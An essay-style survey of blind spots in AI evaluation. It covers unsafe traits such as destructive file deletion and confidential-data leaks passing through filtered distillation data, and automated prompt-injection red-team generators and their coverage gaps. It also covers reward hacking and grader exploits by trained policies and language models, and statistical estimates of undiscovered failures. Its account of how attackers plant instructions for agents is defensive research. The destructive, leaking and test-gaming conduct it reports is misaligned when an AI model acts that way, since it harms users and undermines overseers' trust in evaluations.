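Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tried the same thing with a harmful trait instead of a fondness for wolves. Their teacher tended to delete files and accounts. They had it do safe tasks such as writing reports, discarded every record that mentioned deletion or anything like it, and trained a student on the rest. Given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A control student,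 whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, did so 6.9% of the time. The first student's rate varied widely across three training runs, at 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. A teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase did not pass on the habit, although it may not have learned it strongly enough.

Filtering may have introduced some of the information about the trait. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's records and almost none of the controls', and in one run only 22 of the 60 original prompts remained. A student could in principle learn the trait from the pattern of missing records, which would not be visible in any single record. This can't be the whole explanation, because in larger models the filter kept most of the data and the trait still transferred.

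In July 2026, Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, separated the influence of the prompt from that of the generating model. Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an agent using software tools, some with harmful steps such as slowing down another program's process. A second set was the same records with the harmful steps removed, and a third was harmless from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote another harmless set from the same tasks and instructions. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each set and ran it 1,000 times through a test scenario where an agent can leak confidential information:

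| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless records by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Gemini's harmful records, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Gemini's harmful records, complete | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made practically no difference. Dixit calls this phantom transfer, a name from earlier work in which a prompted teacher's traits passed between model families and survived filtering. Shared starting weights probably don't explain it, since neither Gemini nor Claude is built on Llama. Harmless records did much less damage when the request had been harmless too, so the prompt mattered. The generating model also seems to have mattered, although the gap between Gemini and Claude is only just outside the margin of error. The trait might lie in the choice of tool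 names and arguments or in the order of the steps, but the experiment doesn't show which.

The effect was also narrow. Blackmail stayed below 3% in every case, and tests for scheming found none. Dixit used one student model, trained it by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and used a single prompt for the leaking test. Still, the data left after a developer deletes the bad steps may not be equivalent to data that never contained any.

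### Filling a known gap

Synthetic data can also correct an imbalance that a developer already knows about. When Yu and colleagues added their attributed articles to the real ones, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.5% on news and also improved on the other three kinds of text. Image generators can add objects and backgrounds that a collected dataset lacks, though Nagano, Fujii and colleagues warn in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) that a model may also learn the generator's visual quirks.

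How well synthetic data fills a gap depends on what the developer knows about the missing cases. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that assumptions about the truth matter at least as much as the amount of real data behind a synthetic dataset. Data simulated from the rules of a game can be reliable with hardly any real examples because the rules describe the game completely, but developers rarely have such a complete description of the cases they are missing.

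Amazon tried to build a tool that ranked job applicants. It learned from past résumés, most of them from men, and marked down résumés that indicated the applicant was a woman. Suppose Amazon had made up for the shortage of women's résumés by copying successful men's résumés and changing the names and sports clubs. This would have taught the tool to disregard those details, but it would also have assumed that successful women have the same work histories as successful men. If many of these women had come from other kinds of job or taken a few years out, the copies would not show this, and the tool might still reject them because of their work histories, even if it ignored explicit signs of gender.

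In one of the articles Yu and colleagues generated, ChatGPT filled a gap in the prompt with a wrong assumption. The prompt combined the topic "federal budget", taken from the *New York Times*, with a randomly chosen location, Asia. ChatGPT wrote a story from Tokyo about cuts in Japan's latest federal budget, although Japan has no federal government.

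## Do automated red-team generators find failures outside their authors' categories?

Red-team generators write inputs meant to make a model fail, and they can produce thousands of inputs that their authors would never have thought of. It is harder to establish whether any of these inputs reveal a new kind of failure, because the authors usually decide what the generator searches for and how to count what it finds.

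Much of the recent work is on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and an AI agent reads and follows them as if they came from its user.

### How the generators search

The simplest design gives a language model a list of risks and asks for inputs that might trigger each one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used six: reward hacking, deceptive alignment (only appearing to share the developers' goals), data theft, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), misuse of tools, and manipulation of a model's written reasoning. A language model wrote prompts for each category, a program varied the promising ones, and a detector scored every response on all six categories. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, this method found 47 confirmed failures, while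 human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. The paper describes 12 attack patterns as novel. But because the detector scores only those six categories, a response that was bad in some other way would register only if it resembled one of them.

Rainbow Teaming, a system from 2024, looks for an attack for every cell in a grid with two axes that its designers chose, risk category and attack style (Damianakis and Psounis, *AUTOPI*, 2026). Repeated successes in one cell leave the others empty, so the program can't do well by repeating the easiest attack.

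An attacker can also learn from reward. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained a small language model to reword planted instructions. In the basic version, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if the target model carried out the instruction correctly and 0 otherwise. The instructions, such as unlocking a front door, came from an existing dataset, so the attacker learned how to cause a given harm and got no reward for proposing new ones.

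These attackers are also prone to reward hacking. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the attacker wrote both the prompt and the target text the model had to produce. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model more likely to echo the string.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, trains an attacker and its targets together, a method called self-play. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* how a round works:

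1. The system picks a task, a defender model, a place where the attacker may write (such as one search result), and a goal (such as leaking private data).
2. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject submissions that break the rules.
4. The attacker earns reward for reaching the goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing its task.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find others. The attacker found at least one class of attack this way that was new at the time and that another group discovered independently.

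The attacks were new only in method, because OpenAI's system supplied the goals and the places where the attacker could write. OpenAI made most of the scenarios by converting existing training tasks, so the scenarios probably lack any kind of work that those tasks lack. For harmful requests, a rubric measures how close the answer comes to the worst possible violation of a particular policy, so an attacker gains nothing by finding a harm that no policy mentions.

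### What a coverage figure counts

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) tests personal assistants that keep instructions, memories and skills in files between sessions. Its "inject" setting tests whether outside content can get a malicious instruction into those files. Its "trigger" setting starts with the instruction already there and tests whether it leads to a harmful action. The paper defines 9 risk categories, such as stealing credentials, and 12 attack strategies, which make 108 combinations. An unguided generator tends to return to a few familiar combinations, so AutoRedClaw keeps a tally and directs the generator to neglected ones. Within the first 500 successful attacks, it had covered more than 95 combinations in the trigger setting and more than 65 in the inject setting.

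The generator found at least one working attack in about 88% of the cells in one setting and 60% in the other. This is useful because it rules out 500 versions of the same trick. However, a cell with one success counts as much as a cell with fifty, and an empty cell could mean that the agent resists that combination, that the combination makes no sense, or that the generator is bad at it.

The percentage also depends on how finely the authors divide the space. Crossing the 108 cells with the two settings and the five kinds of file that an attacker might poison gives 1,080 combinations. The benchmark built from these has 330 cases, which cover 100 of the 108 cells, or 93%, but can cover less than a third of the 1,080 combinations.

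AutoRedClaw's tally corrects misweighting within its grid, but it can't reveal a risk that the grid omits. Suppose that none of the nine risk categories covers an assistant that reads a poisoned note and quietly stops passing on messages from its owner's sister. The coverage figure would be the same whether the assistant never did this or did it every time. Adding this failure as a tenth category would expand the grid to 120 cells, and the 95 filled cells would drop from 88% of the total to 79%, although neither the assistant nor the attacks had changed.

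The rules for accepting a test narrow the search further. Each test needs a success condition that a program can check in a file or an application's records, so an assistant that only gives its owner bad advice may leave nothing to check. The attack must also work on a trial agent, which runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro by default, so the system discards attacks that would work only on other models.

Damianakis and Psounis's attacker, AutoPI, works through PIAtlas, a taxonomy from *SoK* (2026). The version they used contains 34 techniques for constructing an injection. Against one model, AutoPI succeeded with 31 of them, while none of three rival attackers succeeded with more than 22. Together, the rivals succeeded with 28, including the 3 that AutoPI missed, so the four systems covered all 34. This result doesn't show whether there are other techniques that PIAtlas leaves out.

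AutoPI also had an advantage because it planned its search using the same taxonomy that was used to measure its variety. When the researchers compared 98 successes from each attacker, its lead shrank to 22.9 techniques against the best rival's 20.4. When they measured variety without the taxonomy, AutoPI led on scenarios that a standard attack couldn't break, but one rival matched or beat it across all scenarios.

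A red-team generator can avoid relying on a fixed list of harms by deriving them from the agent it tests. ASPIRE, a Google system (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), examines an agent's tools before testing and proposes harms based on what the agent can change, remember or reveal. If an agent can cancel deliveries, ASPIRE can propose unwanted cancellations even if nobody put them on a risk list. In the experiments, it covered 98.4% of the tools. Deriving harms this way is better than listing them from memory, because the agent's software provides an outside check on what the list should include. But an email tool can leak a password or tell someone about their own surprise party, and a test that reaches the tool may not check for both.

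### Gaps in existing tests

In *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026), Chang, Nikolić and colleagues examined nine prompt-injection benchmarks along nine dimensions with two possible values each, including whether the user can see the planted instruction, whether it is split across several inputs, whether it takes effect only under some condition, and whether it changes what the agent remembers. Most benchmarks concentrated on the same kind of instruction, one that is visible, readable and in one piece, takes effect unconditionally, and leaves no lasting change. The rarer values appeared mainly in benchmarks built to study them.

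The team then looked for missing combinations. There are 36 ways to choose two of the nine dimensions, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 144. Of these, 19 (13%) were missing from every benchmark. Of the 36 combinations that join two less common values, 15 (42%) were missing.

The number of attacks in a benchmark was a poor guide to its breadth. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different attacks from a public competition, but they all belong to four scenarios. Each scenario determines the attacker's goal, so more entries in the same four would not add new goals. The team labelled the scenarios rather than the individual attacks, so its analysis may miss some variety within them.

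Some of the gaps concealed real failures. The team took 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, in which the model GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted every attack. They had a language model rewrite each case to combine three chosen properties, and the attack then succeeded in 7 of the 40. With MELON, a published defence, it succeeded in 8, and with another, CaMeL, in 1. The sample is small, but the model's perfect record on the original cases was clearly a poor guide to how it would handle these variants. *SoK* similarly found that attackers who adapt to a defence favour methods that curated benchmarks underrepresent.

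Chang and colleagues don't claim their nine dimensions are complete, and they suggest two more: the format of the planted content (text, image or audio) and whether an attack spreads between agents. A tenth two-valued dimension would add 36 combinations, for a total of 180. If no benchmark included attacks that spread, all 18 combinations involving them would be untested, raising the untested share from 13% to 21%.

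### Rewarding variety

Attackers that earn reward only for success tend to repeat themselves. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 84% of AgentDojo scenarios, about twice as many as AutoPI's broad search, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a test of two versions of ASPIRE. The version that only refined promising attacks succeeded more often than the version that only explored (45.5% of tests versus 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 versus 81).

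An obvious remedy is to pay the attacker for variety as well. Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, did this, but found variety hard to measure and printed sample attacks so that readers could judge for themselves. Wen and colleagues tried several measures of similarity, and rewarded their attacker for low scores. In this table, a lower similarity score means more variety:

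| Reward for variety in | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Similarity according to a judge model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Wording | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Meaning | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge's opinion | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each reward greatly improved the score it was based on. But when the researchers read the attacks, they often found the same strategy. The attacker rewarded for varied wording changed capital letters and swapped words. The one rewarded for varied meaning added an irrelevant question, such as why a farmer wears his watch on his left hand, and then made the same request as before.

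A second measure sometimes exposes this. When the reward was based on wording, similarity of meaning rose from 0.65 to 0.72, which should have made the researchers suspicious even if they had not read the attacks. But when the reward was based on meaning, the judge's similarity score fell to 0.01, so the irrelevant questions apparently fooled the judge too. That judge was GPT-4o-mini. A current model would probably do better, but somebody would still have to define what counts as a different strategy.

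Changing the conditions of training may work better than rewarding a score. Wen and colleagues found that training runs with different random seeds could settle on different strategies. In early experiments for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained an attacker against nine defenders, the attacks that succeeded on one defender often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness. This variety came from differences between the defenders, so a weakness that all nine shared would not have encouraged it.

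A narrow generator can also make a model more vulnerable to other kinds of attack when developers train the model on its output. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which the added training attacks clustered around two templates. After training, a different family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

### What people find that generators miss

A direct test of novelty would have people and generators red-team the same system without a shared list of categories, then have someone else sort the failures. There is very little evidence of this kind. Wei and colleagues reported that their generator found more failures than human experts did, but they counted only failures within the generator's own six categories.

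GPT-Red also beat people in a comparison using scenarios from a 2025 public competition. The competition had already set the scenarios and goals, so the comparison measured skill at breaking a given system rather than at noticing a new kind of harm. Wallace and colleagues say that people may still find "novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red."

None of the competition's human-written attacks succeeded when run on GPT-5.6, a model trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks. This is encouraging, but the competitors wrote them for other models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

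The closest thing to a direct test comes from computer security. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) examined four security flaws that human testers had found and an AI agent called ARTEMIS had missed. Given hints, ARTEMIS found each flaw at least once. With the vaguest hints, it rarely found the right one and often reported something less serious instead. The researchers concluded that it mainly had trouble recognising the pattern of a flaw, rather than carrying out the technical work. The sample is small, and agents have improved a great deal since December 2025. Still, an agent that can exploit a flaw once someone points it out has much the same problem as a designer who could easily have added an ambulance to a simulator but didn't think of it.

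The evidence on harms to ordinary users is mostly opinion. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites studies of red-teaming practice in which automation broadened coverage but lacked the understanding of context needed to identify real-world harms. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

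Those interviews are also a reason not to treat human testers as an independent check. Few of the red-teamers used user research to choose which harms to test, and they often started only when the product was nearly ready for release. One interviewee's team did include users, who tried to disrupt the system alongside the professionals.

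## Can blind spots be found from inside the environment?

Outside testers cost money and real-world trials usually cost more, so a team will want to learn what it can from the environment and the trained system alone. It can learn a fair amount about artefacts, some about misweighting, and very little about omissions.

### Watching what optimisers exploit

In 1997 Robert Feldt used artificial evolution to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft after they land on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it found nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. No one could find a bug in the search algorithm, so suspicion fell on the physics simulator. The evolved controllers were applying a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded a landing with no stress on the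 aircraft or the pilot, which earned a perfect score.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this and 31 other cases from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In another, an agent playing the Atari game Q\*bert raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million through a bug that even the game's original developers hadn't known about. In a third, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

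A search algorithm keeps whatever scores well, including actions no engineer would think of trying, so it reaches parts of a simulator that nobody has tested. Feldt found a number overflow this way without having to suspect one first. The designer only has to notice that a score is too good or that the behaviour looks odd.

Designers usually can't spot an omission from inside the environment. If a driving simulator has no ambulances, driving in it is easier, and a policy that would pull over for one earns exactly the same score as a policy that wouldn't. Designers can notice an omission when the task needs the missing thing. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen found that a simulated robot arm was taking five times as long as before to learn to reach a target. When they watched it, they saw the arm whipping its elbow around to turn its whole body. A bug in the new version of the simulator had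 disabled the arm's main motor, which made reaching harder.

Some developers now routinely use exploits to check their environments. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a language model across 147 environments and auditing the records every one to three days. They looked for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score, and inspected the work behind the best three attempts in each environment. They concluded that "the policy", meaning the model being trained, "is the most thorough auditor", and made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, for crashes and broken tasks as well as exploits.

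Some of the exploits revealed badly weighted scoring. In one environment, failure was the expected result in 93% of the visible test cases of one kind, so always reporting failure scored higher than the best honest attempt. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that policies that do nothing or always give the same answer score about zero.

Finding no exploit is weak evidence that an environment is sound, because the result depends on how hard someone looked. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by trying to write code changes that passed the tests but behaved differently from the project's own fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so a team using only the older model would have missed most of what the newer one found. Both models saw part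 of the correct fix, and without it Sonnet 5.5's figure fell to 32.0%. Different behaviour also isn't always wrong, and the two models' figures were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the task mentioned.

Somebody also has to recognise an exploit when it happens. A robot that slides along simulated walls may seem to navigate well until it hits a real wall.

### Removing information that should be necessary

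In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, neural networks had to learn from reward and punishment which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by eating every other object. The clue to this flaw was that the networks succeeded without information they should have needed, and researchers can test for that deliberately.

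The best-known test of this kind comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018). In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Crowd workers built SNLI, a large dataset for this task, by using photo captions as premises and writing one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. The answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so a system that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing.

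Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

The workers had left clues in their wording. To contradict a caption, they often added "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write something possibly true, they added a purpose or a reason. To write something definitely true, they made the caption vaguer. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true hypothesis for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly linked to true hypotheses.

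Each of these hypotheses is good on its own, so checking examples one at a time would not reveal the problem. The researchers only had to name something that should be necessary, the premise, and remove it. They didn't have to guess that "outdoors" was a clue.

Removing the clues afterwards is harder. If the dataset's owners delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a new clue that a hypothesis is not a contradiction. Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in model-written data. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that the models write in some similar ways.

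The method also applies to agents. Suppose an airline's practice environment has 200 test tasks in which a customer asks for a refund. Half the customers hold refundable tickets, and the agent is supposed to look up each booking to find out which. The developers disable the lookup tool, train a new agent from scratch, and test it. An agent with no information about the ticket should be right about 50% of the time and would rarely score above 57% by luck. If the new agent scores 85%, something other than the lookup tool is revealing the ticket type.

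The developers then sort the customers' messages by ticket type and read them. Whoever wrote the tasks had given a sad story to every customer the agent should refuse, to make refusing harder, and a plain request to everyone else. An agent trained with the lookup tool might have learned to refuse people with sad stories. The test exposes this even if nobody had thought about sad stories, because the developers only had to believe that the ticket type mattered.

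The extreme version of this check tests an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. In many of these tasks the right outcome was to refuse a request, and refusing and doing nothing both leave the database unchanged. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same fault in 5 of 115 retail tasks. The check is easy to run, and some newer benchmarks publish the result. In *MultiVerse* (2026), the do-nothing agent passed none of 397 tasks.

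A removal test would probably have caught the coin problem in CoinRun. If the designers had hidden the coin from the agent's view and retrained it, the agent would have scored just as well by running right, showing that no level required seeing the coin. That result would have pointed to the missing levels, those with the coin somewhere else. But the test can only find missing situations that are rearrangements of things the environment already contains. It can't reveal that a simulator lacks ambulances, because there is no ambulance to remove. Removal can also reveal some misweighting. If 90% of the airline's customers should get a refund, an agent without the lookup tool can score 90% by refunding everyone.

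An environment can get a low score on a removal test and still contain shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Together the two words gave away the answer, so a classifier that saw both sentences could be right every time, but one that saw only one sentence could only guess. They found a milder form of this in the real data, where adding just the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. Given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", for example, the classifier correctly answered that the hypothesis was false, apparently because people in captions who face a camera are usually smiling.

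Readers can also easily infer too much from a high score. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis were usually right in cases designed so that the hypothesis alone would mislead. The hypotheses did contain clues to the answer, but the models also made good use of the premise.

To learn what a policy relies on, researchers have to withhold information from it after training. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction, by replacing the instruction with gibberish or nothing. In simulated tasks where one scene could go with ten different instructions, the robot did the right task only 10–13% of the time. Where the arrangement of objects gave away the task, it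 still succeeded 97–100% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which the robot reached for the usual location of a bottle of salad dressing after researchers had removed it from the scene.

Testing a trained policy reveals only the clues that policy uses. Xie and Alanwar trained a policy on images with a coloured square in the corner, whose colour always matched the task. The policy never learned to use the square, probably because it could already follow the written instruction, and removing the square made almost no difference. Tests of that policy would have missed an artefact that was in every training image, and a later policy might well learn to use it.

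### Varying named factors

If a vision model fails on dark scenes viewed from overhead, either the light or the viewpoint could be to blame. A factorial design separates them by testing every combination. Here are some invented error rates:

| | Eye-level camera | Overhead camera |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 4% | 24% |
| Dim light | 10% | 30% |

Dimming the light adds 6 points at either camera position, and moving the camera adds 20 points in either light. A team that compared only the first and last cells would see a rise of 26 points and couldn't divide it between the two causes. If the last cell were 50% instead, dim light would add 6 points at eye level and 26 from overhead. Statisticians call this dependence of one factor's effect on the other an interaction, and no test that changes one factor at a time from the starting point can find it.

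Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, applies this idea to image generators with separate controls for things like lighting and camera angle. For each factor, the method groups the test images by setting and calculates

$$F = \frac{\text{variation in error between the groups}}{\text{variation in error within the groups}}.$$

A value near 1 means that the factor makes no more difference than chance.

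In one experiment, Sarkar trained a model to label every pixel in simple generated scenes. The 500 training scenes all had the same plain background, lighting and camera angle, with no object hidden behind another, and only the objects' material varied. On test scenes where everything varied, background complexity had by far the largest effect ($F$ = 89.8), followed by brightness (10.3), hidden objects (5.9) and the direction of the light (5.8). Camera angle had no statistically significant effect (2.2). An engineer working by intuition might well have spent equal effort on lighting and camera angle, since neither had varied in training, but only lighting had a detectable effect.

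Testing every combination takes many more images as factors are added. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, and Sarkar proposes a plan that covers them with 8 images. But in that plan, the setting of the fourth factor depends on whether the first two match, so its effect can't be distinguished from an interaction between them. Sarkar's experiments used balanced sets of 400 and 5,000 images, so they don't test the 8-image plan.

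Looking at one factor at a time can also hide a shortcut. In a test with simple shapes, Sarkar placed squares on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right in every training image. Horizontal position got an $F$ of only 2.1, which was significant but far below the 45.9 for orientation, where the training data also had a planted gap. This is probably because a model that relied entirely on position would be right about one shape in three at every position, so its average error would not vary with position. The shortcut shows up clearly only when shape and position are examined together.

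Sarkar claims that domain randomisation is a suboptimal special case of this method because it varies everything without first measuring which factors cause errors, but the paper's training results don't support this. In the shapes test, accuracy was 49.9% without extra images, 79.0% with images aimed at the diagnosed gaps, and 85.1% with the same number of images from domain randomisation. Sarkar treats the last figure as an ideal reference because those images came from the full balanced dataset, but a team with a controllable generator could usually produce such a set. Aiming at diagnosed gaps may still be worthwhile when images are hard to produce or there are hundreds of factors, but the experiments don't cover these cases. The experiments do show that the method can find gaps that the researcher planted.

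In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten robot policies that nobody had deliberately biased, varying seven factors one at a time. Changing the camera's viewpoint hurt all ten more than changing the lighting. UniVLA's success rate, for example, fell from 95.2% to 4.3% with new viewpoints and to 59.1% with new lighting. In tests of one policy, pairs of changes lowered success more than their separate effects predicted. Training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations raised one policy's success with new viewpoints from 55.6% to 92.8%.

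Designed experiments are especially good at finding misweighting, because they test each setting equally often, however rare it was in training. They can also find an artefact if one of the factors involves it, and settings that were missing from training if the generator can produce them. However, Sarkar notes that the audit covers only factors that the generator exposes.

### Changing inputs in predictable ways

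The tests so far need a correct answer to score against. Software engineers can test programs without one by using metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998. As *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains, a tester may not know the right output for an input but often knows how the output should change when the input does. For example, a program that squares numbers should give the same result for 7 and −7. If it doesn't, the tester can tell it has a bug without knowing the square of 7.

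For an agent, the output to compare is usually the final state of the world. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), two descriptions of the same task, such as booking a meeting, should lead to the same end state, whatever steps the agent takes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reworded instructions for robots without changing the tasks. Success rates then ranged from 51% to 82% across the models tested, a much wider spread than with the original wording. A second set of rewordings gave different results, so the outcome depends partly on who writes them.

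A system can ignore its input and still pass a test that checks whether its answer stays the same. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions barely affected OpenVLA-OFT. But when they changed the task from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was also in the scene, success fell almost to zero because the robot kept going for the soup. Such a test therefore needs to be paired with one in which the correct answer changes.

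Graders can be tested in the same way. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted them in known ways, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. A sound grader should reject the corrupted outputs, but five accepted clearly wrong ones. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks when another column contained no valid numbers. Language models that had searched the same set of tasks for shortcuts to a passing score had exploited none of these five graders, so the two methods complement each other.

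Transformation tests can catch an artefact when the change breaks it, and misweighting when the change turns a common case into a rare one, but someone has to choose the change. In one of their environments, Zarov and colleagues tried to catch memorised answers by grading each program again on altered test cases. They altered only names and spacing, and one agent passed every altered case because it had stored its answers in a form that ignored both. When they also changed the test cases' structure, the stored answers failed 98.6% of the time.

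All of these methods vary something the environment already contains or that somebody has named. Feng and colleagues point out that a removal test checks one guess about how a model might cheat, and that nobody can list every guess. Naming a new factor brings in knowledge from outside the environment, and so does checking for contradictions with a second model.

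## Can undiscovered failures be estimated from those already found?

If a team's latest tests keep turning up failures it has already seen, it has probably found most of what those tests can reveal, but if nearly every failure is new, many more probably remain. Statisticians can estimate how much is missing without identifying any of the missing failures. Alan Turing devised the best-known method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

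### Failures seen exactly once

Suppose a team gives an office agent (an AI system that does clerical work with software tools) 1,000 tasks from a generator. The agent gets 880 right. The team sorts the 120 failures into 26 types, of which 9 occurred three or more times, 5 occurred twice and 12 occurred once. It wants to know the missing mass, which here is the probability that the next task from the same generator will produce a type of failure that isn't on the list yet. The Good–Turing estimate is

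$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{1000} = 1.2\%,$$

where $n$ is the number of runs and $f_1$ is the number of types that occurred exactly once.

This is because 12 of the 1,000 runs had a type that occurred only once. A run picked at random therefore has a 1.2% chance of having a type that none of the other 999 has, and the next run has almost the same chance of having a type not yet seen.

A failure type with probability $p$ stays unseen for $n$ runs with probability $(1-p)^n$, so it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected missing mass. It occurs exactly once with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, so it adds $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to the expected value of $f_1/n$. The two contributions differ only by a factor of $1-p$, which is close to 1 for rare types, and common types add almost nothing to either total. We can therefore use $f_1/n$ to estimate the missing mass without knowing how many types exist or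 how likely each one is.

The estimate is slightly too high on average, but by no more than $1/n$, or 0.1 percentage points here. A single sample can be further off. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, give a formula for the expected squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2f_2}{n}+\frac{f_1}{n}\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n}\right)\right],$$

where $f_2$ is the number of types that occurred twice, and the formula leaves out terms that matter little when $n$ is large. For the office agent, this gives a typical error of about half a percentage point, so a true value of 0.7% or 1.7% would be no surprise.

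Guarantees that hold for any set of probabilities are much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one that puts the estimate within 16 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, after 1,000 runs. Getting within one point would take about 257,000 runs.

### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which one program (the fuzzer) feeds another huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme compared this to ecologists sampling insects in a rainforest, who want to know how many species they have missed. He treated each input as an insect and the path it took through the tested program's code as its species.

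In the main example, a fuzzer called AFL attacked a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had caused no crashes, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimated chance was about 0.8 in a million. An input that crashed the program would have counted as a new path, so the same figure is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

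This gives a simple stopping rule: the tester chooses an acceptable risk in advance and continues until $f_1/n$ falls below it. Böhme judged that a tester should continue after 12 hours but probably stop after 24, when finding the next new path would take about 1.3 million more inputs. The time since the fuzzer last found something is a less stable measure, because it could change by a factor of 10,000 in seconds.

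Ecologists can also estimate the number of missing species, using a formula from the statistician Anne Chao. For large samples, the estimate is about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ is the number of species seen once and $f_2$ the number seen twice. By Böhme's calculation, AFL had found 78% of its reachable paths after 12 hours and 98% after 24. The office agent had 12 failure types seen once and 5 seen twice, which gives $144/10$, or about 14 missing types. Together, those 14 types would account for only 1.2% of runs.

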